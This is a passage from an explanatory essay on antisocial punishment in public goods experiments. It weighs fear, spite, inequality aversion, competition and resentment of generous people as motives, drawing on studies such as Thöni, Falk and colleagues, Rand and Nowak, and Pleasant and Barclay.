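which comes to 18% in the 2013 game. Since almost half of the players attacked, anyone who guessed this correctly and cared only about money should have attacked too. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, point out that such a game has two stable outcomes, one in which both players hold back and one in which both attack. They use "fear" for the expectation of an attack, because nobody has any reason to strike first unless they think the other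 player will.

Later experiments changed the amounts of money.

| Experiment | Starting amount (yen) | Victim's loss (yen) | Chance of an attack at which striking pays | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 | 1,000 | above 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues, one person against one | 500 | 400 | above 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 500 | above 33% | 19% |

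Each strike cost 100 yen. The share of players who attacked doesn't closely follow the break-even point, so they probably weren't doing this calculation. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), about a fifth of the 176 students attacked, even though attacking lost money on average. The experiment also grouped students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and they attacked members of their own group and the other group at exactly the same rate. Hostility to outsiders, one of the motives Herrmann and colleagues list, therefore doesn't seem necessary for an attack, although a shared taste in painting is a weak bond.

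In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls this defensive aggression because people pay to protect what they have, even though both sides would do best if neither struck.

### Larger stakes and longer games

The button game lasts a minute and costs the victim a few hundred yen, whereas the first-strike game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) lasts many rounds. Two players build up earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer deactivate the attacker. Abbink and de Haan ran four versions to separate spite, fear of other people's spite, and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could greatly reduce hostility. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80% of the players struck, although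 they gained no money by it.

People can therefore do a lot of damage because they wrongly believe others are spiteful. An observer who saw only the strikes would probably conclude the players were spiteful themselves.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added weapons to the game. Their 228 students in Australia played in pairs and could buy one "rocket" in each of twelve rounds. A player who struck with more rockets safely deactivated the other player, but a strike with equal numbers ruined both, and a player who struck with fewer ruined only themselves. In the basic version, where players could see each other's rockets, one player got ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as one player got ahead.

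Three of the thirteen strikes came in the last round, when the victim could no longer threaten anyone. Abbink and colleagues note that these might reflect spite. In a survey afterwards, 82% of the students who had bought rockets said they wanted security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate the other player. These answers are weaker evidence than the timing of the strikes, because self-defence is also the more respectable motive to claim.

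When Abbink and colleagues hid each player's rockets from the other, players struck in only three of 29 pairs. In all three, the two players turned out to be equally armed, and both were ruined. One of the strikers later said it had been a mistake. In 16 other pairs, a player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and none of these players struck. Players bought about as many rockets as in the basic version, so they seem to have been just as worried, but they held back when they couldn't be sure that a strike would disarm the other player.

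This makes it harder to apply the results to the public goods game, where a fine never disarms anyone. If frightened people strike only when striking protects them, fear shouldn't lead D to fine A. But a player whose strike failed in the rocket game could lose everything, while a useless fine costs D only a token or two. People may well act on fear or anger when it costs so little. The disarming games show that people readily attack because they expect an attack, but not that they pay for fines that offer no protection, which is what pre-emptive retaliation would have to mean in the 16-city experiment.

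### Separating expected punishment from other motives

Cheung measured what people expected but didn't change it, while Simunovic and colleagues changed how much people had to fear. Experimenters need to do both, because guesses about other people's expectations are often wrong. Mifune and colleagues predicted that players facing a group of three would attack more than players facing one person, since people tend to think of groups as more aggressive. But individuals were no more likely to attack a group than to attack another individual. Groups of three attacked individuals about twice as often as players attacked in the other conditions. Perhaps the groups thought a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike first, or perhaps they attacked because they had more to lose in total. Mifune and colleagues can't tell which, because their questionnaire afterwards covered only demographics.

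In a public goods game, experimenters could ask each player how many punishment points they expect from each other member, not just in total. A player who is retaliating in advance should punish most heavily the members from whom they expect the most points. The answers would also show whether free riders who punish other free riders are afraid of them. Asking before the punishment stage might make players think about being punished, and asking afterwards might lead them to justify what they had done, so it would make sense to ask half of the players before and half after.

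Hostile people may simply expect others to be hostile. An experiment could address this by varying players' expectations at random. Some players could see a true record of earlier participants who fined low contributors heavily, and others a true record of a group that hardly fined anyone. If expected punishment is a cause, players who saw the harsher record should punish cooperators more. The two sets of players would be equally spiteful on average, so spite alone wouldn't produce the difference.

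Revenge is harder to separate from pre-emptive retaliation, because a player who was fined last round usually expects another fine. The experimenter could separate the two by sometimes announcing, after contributions but before punishment, that only one member can punish that round. Suppose D was fined in the previous round and is now the only one who can punish. Since nobody can fine D this round, a fine on A would point to revenge rather than fear. If D has never been fined and still fines A under these conditions, neither revenge nor fear explains it, and spite becomes a much better explanation.

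Changing the price of punishment would be less useful for this purpose. A 1:1 price would remove the reason to punish both for someone who wants to keep a lead over A despite an expected fine and for someone who only wants to increase that lead.

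## Is it spite?

Suppose D has never received a fine and doesn't expect one, but still pays to take tokens from A. D may simply want A to have less. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, re-examined the first round of punishment in the 16 cities. Nobody had a fine to avenge in that round, though players may already have feared being fined. In Muscat, Minsk, Samara, Riyadh and Dnipropetrovsk, people who had given less than the punisher were not clearly more likely to be fined than people who had given as much or more. In the last three of these cities, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

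Economists use "spite" for two different motives. Someone with relative-payoff spite pays to harm another person in order to improve their own position relative to that person's. Someone with harm-seeking spite values the other person's loss for its own sake. If D had to give up six tokens to destroy six of A's, the gap between them would stay the same, so relative-payoff spite would give D no reason to do it, but harm-seeking spite might.

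Envy is different from both. An envious person wants to bring down someone who has more, while a spiteful person will also push down someone who already has less.

### What a fine does to D's lead

Every player receives the same amount from the shared project, so before punishment their earnings differ only by what they kept. For any two players,

$$\pi_i - \pi_j = g_j - g_i$$

A gave 16 tokens more than D and therefore earned 16 fewer. In every case of antisocial punishment, the target gave at least as much as the punisher, so the target had no more money than the punisher when the punishment stage began. A low contributor who fines a high contributor already has more money and is widening the gap. Envy of A's earnings can't explain D's fine, because A has less than anyone else in the group.

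D's two points widen the lead over A, but they also cost D two tokens that B and C get to keep.

| D's lead over | Before the fine | After two points on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| the average of the other three | 11.33 | 11.33 |

Thöni calls this a serious flaw in the idea that people punish cooperators to get ahead. In a group of $n$ players where each token spent removes $f$ tokens, a punisher gains $f-1$ on the target and loses one token to each of the $n-2$ others. Adding these up, the total change is

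$$(f-1)-(n-2) = f+1-n$$

At a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:3, this comes to +1 in a group of three, zero in a group of four and −1 in a group of five. Fining everyone doesn't help either. If D assigned one point to each of the others, all four players would lose three tokens and every gap would stay the same.

Relative-payoff spite can therefore explain D's fine only if D compares earnings with A in particular, or doesn't think about B and C. That is possible, since players decide on each fine separately and can easily see that a point costs them one token and the target three. But it's not obvious why D would pick A as a rival, since C is closest to overtaking D and A is furthest behind.

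Harm-seeking spite doesn't have this problem, because B's and C's positions don't matter to someone who only wants A to lose money. But it also gives D no reason to choose A over the others, since each token D spends does the same harm to any target. This fits Cheung's experiment, in which players who gave nothing didn't single out high contributors.

### Could a dislike of inequality explain it?

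D earned the most in the group, so a dislike of inequality should have stopped D from taking money from the poorest member. But most groups also contain people in the middle, and for them the answer is less obvious. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula for inequality aversion in 1999. If $x_i$ is what player $i$ has after punishment, the player's utility is

$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

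Here $\alpha_i$ measures how much it bothers the player to have less than others, and $\beta_i$ how much it bothers the player to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that having less bothers people at least as much as having more ($\alpha_i \geq \beta_i \geq 0$), and that nobody would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead over others ($\beta_i < 1$).

Thöni showed that people with these preferences will sometimes punish a cooperator. In one of his examples, a player called the enforcer gave 9 tokens, and the other three gave 0, 11 and 20. Only the enforcer punishes, and the rules are those of the 16-city game, except that fines can be any amount. The table shows each player's earnings after the enforcer chooses the best fines for a mild ($\alpha = 1$) or a strong ($\alpha = 4$) dislike of having less, with $\beta = 0.6$ in both cases.

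| Player | Contribution | Before punishment | Mild dislike | Strong dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | 9 | 27 | 25 | 20 |
| Free rider | 0 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle contributor | 11 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Full contributor | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The mild enforcer stops fining the free rider once the cost has reduced the enforcer's earnings to the middle contributor's level. The strong enforcer keeps fining the free rider, and also takes five tokens from the middle contributor to avoid falling behind that player, who spends nothing on fines. This counts as antisocial punishment because the middle contributor gave more than the enforcer. Thöni remarks that it may not be so "perverse", since the person punished leaves others to discipline free riders.

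Inequality aversion can produce antisocial fines only in this roundabout way, so Thöni can check two conditions. First, the punisher must not have the highest earnings in the group. Second, the punisher must also fine someone who earned more, because without that expense the punisher is in no danger of falling behind.

Most antisocial fines fail these tests. Thöni first looked at an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, in which 120 people played six rounds with new partners each time. Top earners took an average of 1.60 tokens from each player who had earned no more than they had, compared with 0.43 tokens for other punishers. Top earners caused 78% of the losses from antisocial punishment. The second condition also went unmet in most cases. In 79 of the 105 cases of antisocial punishment, the punisher fined no free rider.

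Other data gave similar results. In one-round games with 265 people in Russia and Switzerland, 72% of those who punished antisocially did not fine any free riders. The figure was about 76% across the 16 cities and above half in each of them. In 14 of the cities, top earners also punished antisocially more harshly than other players did. The difference was most striking in Athens, where top earners took 4.03 tokens per target and other players took 0.86.

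This is strong evidence against inequality aversion as the main motive, but it isn't direct evidence of spite. The top earner in a group is also its lowest contributor, who has the most reason to expect fines and often has earlier ones to avenge. When all members give the same amount, they all count as top earners.

Thöni's proof also assumes that only the inequality-averse players punish. If D expected B and C to assign D six points in total, D would expect to finish with 18 tokens, two behind A. Assigning one point to A would then leave them both with 17. So a top earner could punish a cooperator out of inequality aversion, but only if the top earner expected to be punished heavily.

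The same formula can describe spite if $\beta_i$ is negative, which means the player enjoys being ahead. *The cognitive basis of social behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015) used this idea to separate envy from spite among 150 students at an American university. Each student chose between pairs of payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. When the choice was between $2 each and $2 for themselves with $4 for the partner, 42% chose $2 each. When the choice was between $2 each and $2 for themselves with $1 for the partner, 14% chose to leave the partner with $1.

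Neither choice cost the student anything. Preventing someone else from getting ahead was three times as common as pushing someone down from an equal position, and only pushing someone down resembles what D does to A. The 14% could have had either kind of spite, since leaving the partner with $1 both hurt the partner and put the student ahead.

### When a fine can't widen the gap

*Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005) tested for relative-payoff spite by varying the ratio of the target's loss to the punisher's cost. It compared a high ratio with a ratio of 1:1, at which a fine leaves the gap between punisher and target unchanged. Students in Zurich played a single round in anonymous groups of three. Each could cooperate or defect, and a defector always earned 20 tokens more than a cooperator in the same group. If two cooperated and one defected, the cooperators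 earned 24 tokens each and the defector earned 44.

As in Cheung's experiment, players chose their fines in advance for every possible case. For 120 of the students, each token spent on a fine removed $3\tfrac{1}{3}$ tokens from a cooperator or 2.5 from a defector. For the other 93, it removed only one token from either. The table shows the share of students willing to punish.

| | High ratio | 1:1 |
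|---|---|---|
| Defectors who fined cooperators | 34.0% | 0% |
| Defectors who fined other defectors | 40.4% | 2.2% |
| Cooperators who fined defectors | 68.5% | 59.6% |
| Cooperators who fined other cooperators | 6.8% | 0% |

At the high ratio, a third of the defectors were willing to punish a cooperator. At 1:1, none of the 46 defectors was, and only one punished anybody. Cooperators hardly changed their behaviour. Those who punished defectors removed about eight tokens on average in both conditions, even though this cost them roughly 2.5 times as much at 1:1. Falk and colleagues conclude that cooperators want to retaliate against unfair behaviour, while defectors want to increase the difference between their own earnings and other people's.

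The relative-payoff account also works better here than in the 16-city game. In a group of three at the high ratio, a defector who fines a cooperator gains more relative to the target than they lose relative to the third player. At 1:1, the defector gains nothing relative to the target and loses ground to the third player.

But harm also costs much more at a 1:1 ratio. A defector paid a full token to destroy one of a cooperator's tokens, compared with 0.3 tokens at the high ratio. Someone with only a mild desire to harm others might pay 0.3 tokens but not a full one.

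This is a bigger problem than it may seem, because in a simple model with one target the two kinds of spite lead to the same choices. Let $h$ be the value, in a harm-seeker's own tokens, of making the target lose one token. The harm-seeker cares about $x_i - h x_j$. Let $k$ be the value that someone with relative-payoff spite places on each token of lead. That person cares about

$$x_i + k(x_i - x_j) = (1+k)\left(x_i - \frac{k}{1+k}\,x_j\right)$$

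which is the harm-seeker's formula with $h = k/(1+k)$, multiplied by a constant. This value of $h$ is always below one. So a person who wants a bigger lead over the target makes exactly the same choices as a person who wants the target to suffer but cares less about the target's tokens than about their own. Both stop punishing at 1:1.

The experiment rules out a stronger form of harm-seeking, in which a defector would give up a token to make a cooperator lose one. None of the 46 defectors wanted to do this, while 60% of the cooperators were willing to do it to a defector. Pre-emptive retaliation to protect a lead also remains possible, since it too would stop at this 1:1 ratio.

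The 16-city game separates the two kinds of spite better, because someone who compares themselves with the whole group gains nothing from a fine, while a harm-seeker would still buy it if $h$ were above one third. Students in Athens and Muscat punished cooperators, which is some evidence for harm-seeking, unless the punishers were comparing themselves with one rival at a time.

To check whether deciding in advance mattered, Falk and colleagues ran another version in which 102 students saw what the others had done before choosing their fines. Four of the 23 defectors (17.4%) fined cooperators, about half the share in the main experiment, although the average severity was similar. With so few defectors, the difference in share could easily be due to chance.

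Raihani and Bshary report that several other experiments also found antisocial punishment to be extremely rare at a 1:1 ratio compared with punishment of people who behaved badly. In Bone and Raihani's theft game, however, players seldom punished an innocent partner even at 1:3. A higher ratio seems to make spiteful fines possible, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause them.

### When position is worth money

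Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, based players' final prizes only on their rank. Eighty Hungarian students played ten rounds in groups of four. The player with the most points won 5,000 forints, and the others won 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000. Players could see one another's running totals throughout. From the sixth round, they could also take points from each other, giving up one point for every four they removed. At that rate, punishing someone improves the punisher's position even relative to the group average.

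Contributions fell over the first five rounds and didn't recover when fines became possible. How much a player gave, compared with the rest of the group, didn't predict how much they fined others or were fined themselves. Players with fewer points than the rest of their group punished more, clearly so in the last two rounds. Players with more points tended to receive more punishment, but this was statistically significant in only one round.

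Paál and Bereczkei also found no sign of revenge, since players who had just received heavy fines didn't punish more than others. They acknowledge that 80 people is a small sample. All 80 students played the competitive version, so the comparison with ordinary public goods games relies on other researchers' experiments.

These students weren't necessarily spiteful, because the prizes made it profitable to harm a rival. The experiment is more useful for showing how people punish when they compete, which isn't much like D's fine on A. People who were behind punished more, whereas in the data Thöni examined, antisocial punishment came mostly from people who were already ahead.

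Free riders usually earn the most in an ordinary round, so a player trying to climb the ranking would fine them. An experimenter would probably record this as an attempt to enforce cooperation. Competition for rank may therefore explain some punishment that looks fair more easily than it explains the punishment of cooperators. A player already in the lead might fine cooperators to stay there, but should worry more about the player in second place.

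### Destroying money without a history

Thöni suggests that some players may enjoy destroying other people's property. High earners can do this without falling behind the others in earnings, which would fit his finding that they do most of the antisocial punishing. Experimenters have looked for this taste in games where players contribute nothing and have done nothing wrong.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, called their version the joy-of-destruction game. Over repeated rounds, two players each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. In one condition, the computer also destroyed money at random, so players couldn't tell whether a loss was bad luck or the other player's doing. Players in that condition destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. When players could see what had happened, destruction was rare and the victims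 retaliated.

Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the 40% to a "visceral pleasure of being nasty". The random losses protected nasty players from retaliation, but they may also have provoked some of the destruction. A player who lost money had reason to suspect the other player and might have wanted revenge. A player who expected to lose money might have destroyed some of the other player's money to avoid falling behind.

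Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, reduced this problem by having people play only once. Both players started with the same amount and could pay to reduce the other's money. In one condition, there was a chance that the other player would lose the money anyway. People were significantly more likely to destroy it in that condition, which Abbink and Herrmann interpret as a lower moral cost. Perhaps it feels less bad to destroy money that might have been lost anyway. Nobody had an earlier loss to avenge, but players could still expect an attack because both decided at the same time.

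The preemptive strike game gives some idea of how much this expectation matters. When only one player had a working button, one person in 26 attacked, even though spending 100 yen would have destroyed 1,000 yen of the other player's money. A harm-seeker would have pressed the button if $h$ were above 0.1, a much weaker taste for harm than punishment in the 16-city game requires. But the victim would have known who attacked. Punishers in the 16-city game stayed anonymous, which gave them some of the concealment that Abbink and Sadrieh's players had.

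The figures from these experiments range from about 4% of people, in a game played once, to almost 40% of decisions, in a game played repeatedly. They aren't directly comparable, and how often people do harm also seems to depend on what they can hide and what they expect from the other player. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which reports two meta-analyses of such games, describes the research as smaller and more varied than the research on prosocial behaviour. It's hard to choose a single figure from these experiments to apply to the public goods game.

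Money-burning games don't separate the two kinds of spite either. When both players start with the same amount and burning money costs less than the amount burned, a player who burns the other's money both hurts that person and moves ahead.

Psychologists have tried to measure the taste for harm directly by asking people whether they enjoy hurting or humiliating others. Stefan Pfattheicher, Johannes Keller and Goran Knezevic reported in 2017 that people who scored higher on everyday sadism punished cooperators more in public goods games. They linked this to intuitive rather than deliberate decisions. Corgnet and colleagues similarly found that students who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to make spiteful choices, but also egalitarian ones.

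The sadism result is the most direct evidence for harm-seeking spite, because enjoying other people's pain is different from wanting to be richer than they are. But it is a correlation, and people who enjoy cruelty may also contribute less, be fined more and expect more hostility, so some of their punishment could be revenge or pre-emptive retaliation. We also can't infer from it how many of the people who punish cooperators are sadists. The defectors in Zurich stopped punishing at 1:1, so any enjoyment of cruelty was evidently not enough to make them punish at that price.

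### Punishment as protection against competitors

Rand and Nowak built a model of how evolution could leave people willing to lose money to hurt someone who helps them. Players can cooperate, defect or be "loners", who stay out of the game and take a fixed payoff. After the game, everyone can pay to fine anyone else in their group, including loners.

Without punishment, the three types replace each other in a cycle. Defectors do better than cooperators, loners do better than a group full of defectors, and cooperators do better than loners once there are enough cooperators to play together. Many earlier models added only one kind of punisher, a cooperator who fines defectors. These punishers end the cycle in favour of cooperation because they stop defectors from spreading among the cooperators.

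Rand and Nowak let every type punish every other type. A strategy consists of one of three actions and a yes-or-no decision for each of cooperators, defectors and loners about whether to fine them, so there are $3 \times 2^3 = 24$ strategies. Players are more likely to copy the strategies of those who earn more (or, in the biological reading, those who earn more are more likely to have offspring), and new strategies occasionally appear at random. The table gives each type's long-run share, averaged over 100,000 sets of payoffs.

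| | No punishment | Only cooperators can punish, and only defectors | Everyone can punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 34% | 87% | 34% |
| Defectors | 18% | 6% | 30% |
| Loners | 48% | 8% | 37% |

When everyone can punish, cooperation falls back to its level without punishment. About 40% of the population follow strategies that punish cooperators, and roughly four fifths of those are loners.

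In one of Rand and Nowak's settings, for example, groups have five members, a loner earns 1, and each fine takes 0.3 from the punisher and 1 from the target. Suppose a single cooperator appears in a population of loners who fine cooperators. The cooperator has nobody to cooperate with, so it also earns 1, but fines from the other four members of its group bring it down to −3. Each of those loners ends at 0.7. Punishing leaves them slightly worse off, but the cooperator ends up far worse off than they do, and in this model a strategy spreads by doing better than its rivals. Cooperators are rare in this population, so the loners seldom lose anything by punishing. If they never punished, cooperators could eventually become common enough to replace them.

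Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is mostly a self-interested way to protect oneself against potential competitors, whoever they are. The model produces high cooperation mainly when the shared project pays very well and fines do little damage.

No one can opt out of the 16-city game, so Rand and Nowak needed another way to compare the model with people's behavior. They predicted that people who would rather be loners give less and punish cooperators more when they have to play. In their first online experiment, 73 people could join a public goods game or take a fixed 50 cents, and then played a second game in which nobody could opt out. The 32% who had taken the 50 cents gave about 20 of their 40 cents in the second game, compared with about 31 for the rest.

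In the second experiment, 196 people made the same choice and then played a compulsory game in which each cent spent on punishment took three cents from the target. Those who had opted out spent an average of about 2.4 cents punishing each target who gave at least as much as they did, twice as much as the others spent. They were clearly harsher than the others towards people who gave 30 or 40 cents, but not towards people who gave less.

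Simple spite doesn't predict this result, because someone who wanted everyone to lose money would have fined low contributors more as well. The result fits the model, in which loners have most to fear from cooperators, but it would also fit resentment of generous people.

People in the experiments may instead have opted out and punished because they expected strangers to cheat or attack them. Rand and Nowak call their evidence preliminary and accept that intuitions formed in optional games aren't the only possible explanation. When they ran the model without the option to stay out, antisocial punishment still spread, but cooperation never did better than defection, so this version can't explain why people in most laboratories cooperate as much as they do. Their argument works only if people brought habits into the laboratory from a world in which they could walk away.

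Raihani and Bshary argue more broadly that punishment often serves competition. They point out that people punish in the last round of a game, when the target can't respond by behaving better, and even when the target will never learn of the punishment. In one single-round experiment, free riders punished as much as cooperators did. If people compete mainly with their neighbours for food, status or mates, harming a neighbour could benefit them even if it doesn't change the neighbour's behaviour. High contributors could be threatening competitors even when they earn less, since people may prefer them as partners.

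Much of this evidence also fits other motives. An angry person may want revenge in the last round as much as in any other, and a secret fine still harms its target. Raihani and Bshary themselves describe experiments that suggest that punishment serves as a deterrent. In one, people spent more on punishing unhelpful partners when future partners would hear about it, and those with a reputation for punishing received more help.

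A competitive advantage also depends on the number of competitors. When D harms A, B and C also gain on A, without paying anything. In the 16-city game, D therefore gains nothing relative to the group average, and in a larger group with the same fee-to-fine ratio, D would fall behind it. Raihani and Bshary's argument thus requires competition to be local, so that the person harmed is one of only a few competitors.

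Competition may explain why people evolved a willingness to punish cooperators, but it doesn't explain their motives when they do it. The loners in Rand and Nowak's model have no feelings and just follow a rule about whom to fine. In people, natural selection could have produced the same behaviour through enjoyment of harm, a desire to be ahead, fear of rivals or dislike of generous people.

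## Is it resentment of people who make others look bad?

A's 20 tokens earned D 8 tokens, but they also made D's contribution of 4 look small. Psychologists use the term do-gooder derogation for disparaging or punishing people because their good conduct makes others look or feel worse by comparison. This kind of resentment gives D a good reason to punish A instead of C, because A gave the most, while spite does not.

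Researchers use the term for three different ideas. A's generosity may make D feel like a worse person, even if nobody else knows about it. It may lower D's standing with an observer. Or A may have broken an unwritten rule about how much people should give, which could annoy B and C as much as D.

The free rider, D, may have less to resent than B or C, because D comes last with or without A. Without A, the group's average would be 10 tokens, which is what C gave. A raises the average to 12.5, which puts C below it. If somebody were choosing the most generous member as a partner, they would choose A instead of B.

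### Feeling judged

In *Holier than me?* (2007), the social psychologist Benoît Monin proposed that this resentment can come from a threat to self-image. Most people like to think they are good. Someone who behaves better can make them doubt it, and thinking less of that person is one way to get rid of the doubt.

In 2008, Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez reported four experiments on how people judge someone who refuses to go along with something. In one, participants made a speech against their own views and then judged someone who had refused on principle to do the same. They disliked the refuser, but people who hadn't taken part preferred the refuser to someone who had complied. Another experiment linked the dislike to a belief that the refuser would look down on people who went along. In the last, the dislike disappeared when participants first described a trait or value that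 mattered to them. This is good evidence that the dislike comes from a threatened self-image, because describing one's own values doesn't change what the refuser did or who else knows about it.

In 2012, Julia Minson and Monin asked meat-eaters about a more familiar kind of do-gooder, vegetarians. When participants wrote down words they associated with vegetarians, 47% included negative ones. Participants who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior wrote words that were more negative. People who dislike vegetarians for other reasons may also assume that vegetarians are smug, so this correlation doesn't show that feeling judged came before the dislike.

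Minson and Monin's second study is more informative because it varied the order of the questions. Some participants predicted how vegetarians would judge meat-eaters before rating vegetarians themselves, and others did so afterwards. Those who made the prediction first rated vegetarians less favourably. Expecting criticism therefore seems to cause some of the dislike, at least when people have just been thinking about it.

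The participants could say something unkind about vegetarians for free, but D has to give up a token for every point assigned to A. A has also just earned D eight tokens, whereas vegetarians don't usually make meat-eaters richer. Many people who would grumble about A might not pay to punish A, so we can't use the 47% to estimate how many players would punish A.

In the public goods game, it's also hard to separate feeling judged from fear of a fine. A can express disapproval of D only by taking D's tokens, so D will probably expect both disapproval and a fine, or neither. Cheung found that students who punished antisocially expected more fines than other students did. They could have been retaliating in advance, but people who felt judged would also expect more fines. Telling D that nobody else can punish this round would help here too, because it would remove the fear of a fine, while a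 player who felt judged might still resent A.

### Raising the bar

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, set out to study how people treat group members who abuse a shared resource. They were surprised to find that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and took little.

According to WSU News, a university news service, psychology students in the studies received points that they could keep or swap for meal vouchers, and giving up points improved their group's chance of winning money. Each student seemed to be in a group of five, but the experimenters had invented the other four members. Most of the invented members gave up one point for each voucher, but one often made lopsided swaps, either taking many vouchers for no points or giving up many points for few vouchers.

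Most students said they wouldn't want to work with the greedy member again, and most said the same about the unselfish member, often because that person made them look bad or was breaking the rules. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021), a review of the social costs of generosity, quotes some of the students' explanations. One student said, "No one else is doing what he does. He makes us all look bad." Another complained, "Next to Person Blue I look like a bad guy", but denied being one.

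Like the meat-eaters, the second student seems worried about an unflattering comparison. The first is harder to classify, because "No one else is doing what he does" is a complaint about breaking a norm, while "he makes us all look bad" is a complaint about reputation. The three accounts may be easier to separate in theory than in a person's actual motives.

Someone who gives away points for almost nothing might be an unreliable partner, so Parks and Stone ran two follow-up studies to check whether students found the unselfish member confused or unpredictable. Neither possibility explained the result. In a fourth study, some students thought the unselfish member was setting an undesirable standard, and others thought the person was breaking the rules. Students with either view wanted the person out of the group.

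A player may resent a higher standard because it lowers their earnings, rather than out of vanity. Suppose A's example pressures D into giving 20 tokens instead of 4. Each extra token costs D a net 0.6, so the increase costs 9.6 tokens, more than the eight D gets from A's contribution. D would have been better off if neither had given so much. But if A's example also leads B and C to raise their contributions to 20, D earns another 5.6 tokens and comes out ahead. A selfish player should therefore object to A only if the others don't respond to A's example.

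Parks and Stone's participants occasionally suspected that the unselfish member had ulterior motives and wasn't really generous. This is a different reason to dislike someone from resentment, which involves believing that the other person has behaved better than you have. Raihani and Power give such suspicion as one of the two main reasons why good deeds have social drawbacks for the people who do them. The other is that observers sometimes think the good deed will harm them, for example by making them look worse.

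Raihani and Power describe several studies in which people who advertised their good deeds were seen as less generous. By about the age of eight, children also think better of someone who helps in private than in public. Adults who donate to charity online are more likely to hide their name or the amount when the gift is unusually large, which suggests that generous people expect some hostility. Raihani and Power note, however, that most of these studies took place in Western, educated and relatively rich societies.

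Suspicion probably matters less in an anonymous public goods game, since A can't use a large contribution to build a reputation outside the group. But D might still think A is giving a lot at first to persuade everyone else to give, and plans to keep the tokens later.

### Giving more than the group expects

Kyle Irwin and Christine Horne developed the norm-breaking version in their 2013 paper *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment*. They argue that group members come to expect a usual level of giving and may punish someone for departing from it, even when the departure helps everyone. The punisher doesn't need to feel inferior. B, who gave 16 tokens, might fine A for giving too much and D for giving too little.

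However, people don't seem to treat all departures from usual behaviour alike. The 2024 study *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* used a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect, and defecting pays better for the individual. Players could pay to punish, and the experimenters varied whether most of a player's partners cooperated or defected. If punishment were mainly about conformity, people should punish defectors less when most people defect. As its title indicates, the study concluded that people were punishing defection rather than nonconformity. But players could only cooperate or defect, so the game didn't allow for the excessive generosity that Parks and Stone's students disliked.

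Research on children also suggests that people accept a norm against selfishness more readily than one against generosity. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers told children from several societies which choices it was right to punish. In some societies, the instruction to punish selfish choices influenced children more than the instruction to punish generous ones. The researchers think these children were already sure that punishing generosity was wrong, but less sure about punishing selfishness. If so, seeing their group give small amounts for a few rounds probably wouldn't be enough to convince people in these societies that generosity deserved a fine.

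Other experiments have found that people prefer group members who exceed a norm to those who fall short of it, which seems to conflict with Parks and Stone. Kim (2019), in *Different Reactions to Deviant Group Members in the Public Goods Dilemma*, argues that the group's task may explain the disagreement, and tested this with a game between groups. People may put up with someone who makes them look bad if they need that person's help. This also applies to the ordinary public goods game, where a player who drives A's contributions down loses 0.4 tokens for every token A stops giving.

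### Competing to be chosen

The best experimental evidence for do-gooder derogation comes from *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (Pleasant and Barclay, 2018), which compared public goods games with and without an observer who would choose one of the players as a partner. The observer gave players a financial reason to look generous.

The Association for Psychological Science describes the procedure in *You're Making Us Look Bad!* Groups of four played five rounds. The experimenters doubled players' donations and divided the total equally, so a donated dollar returned 50 cents to each player. After each round, players could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 from another group member.

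Half of the groups played only this game. The others had a fifth member, an observer who saw what everyone donated and chose one player each round for a trust game. In a trust game, one person decides how much money to hand to another, the money grows, and the recipient decides how much to return. The observer handed over the money, so they had good reason to choose someone generous. The chosen player could earn extra money, and looking less generous than the others reduced a player's chance of earning it.

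Without an observer, donations rose over the five rounds and players mostly punished people who gave little. With an observer, players punished cooperators much more and donations didn't rise. *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, Barclay's own account of the experiment in The Conversation, reports that good cooperators received five times as much punishment when players were competing for a partner. The difference is large, but the ratio may exaggerate it because cooperators received little punishment without an observer.

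Pleasant and Barclay checked three other possible reasons why antisocial punishment increased when an observer was present, and concluded that none of them explained the increase. Players might have donated different amounts, which would change how many high contributors there were to punish. They might have punished low contributors more, giving those players more fines to avenge. More people might also have misunderstood the rules, because the extra game made them more complicated.

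Competition for a partner increased antisocial punishment even after controlling for revenge, so earlier fines on low contributors can't explain the whole increase. Fear of being fined is harder to rule out, because the reported checks don't include asking players how much punishment they expected.

Pleasant and Barclay interpret antisocial punishment as a strategy that low contributors use to avoid looking bad. A fine doesn't change the donation the observer has already seen, but it may lead the target to give less in the next round. The strategy seems to have worked, since Barclay says the fines made good cooperators give less. Fu and Putterman's estimates for the 16 cities also suggest that people who gave at least the group average gave less after being fined.

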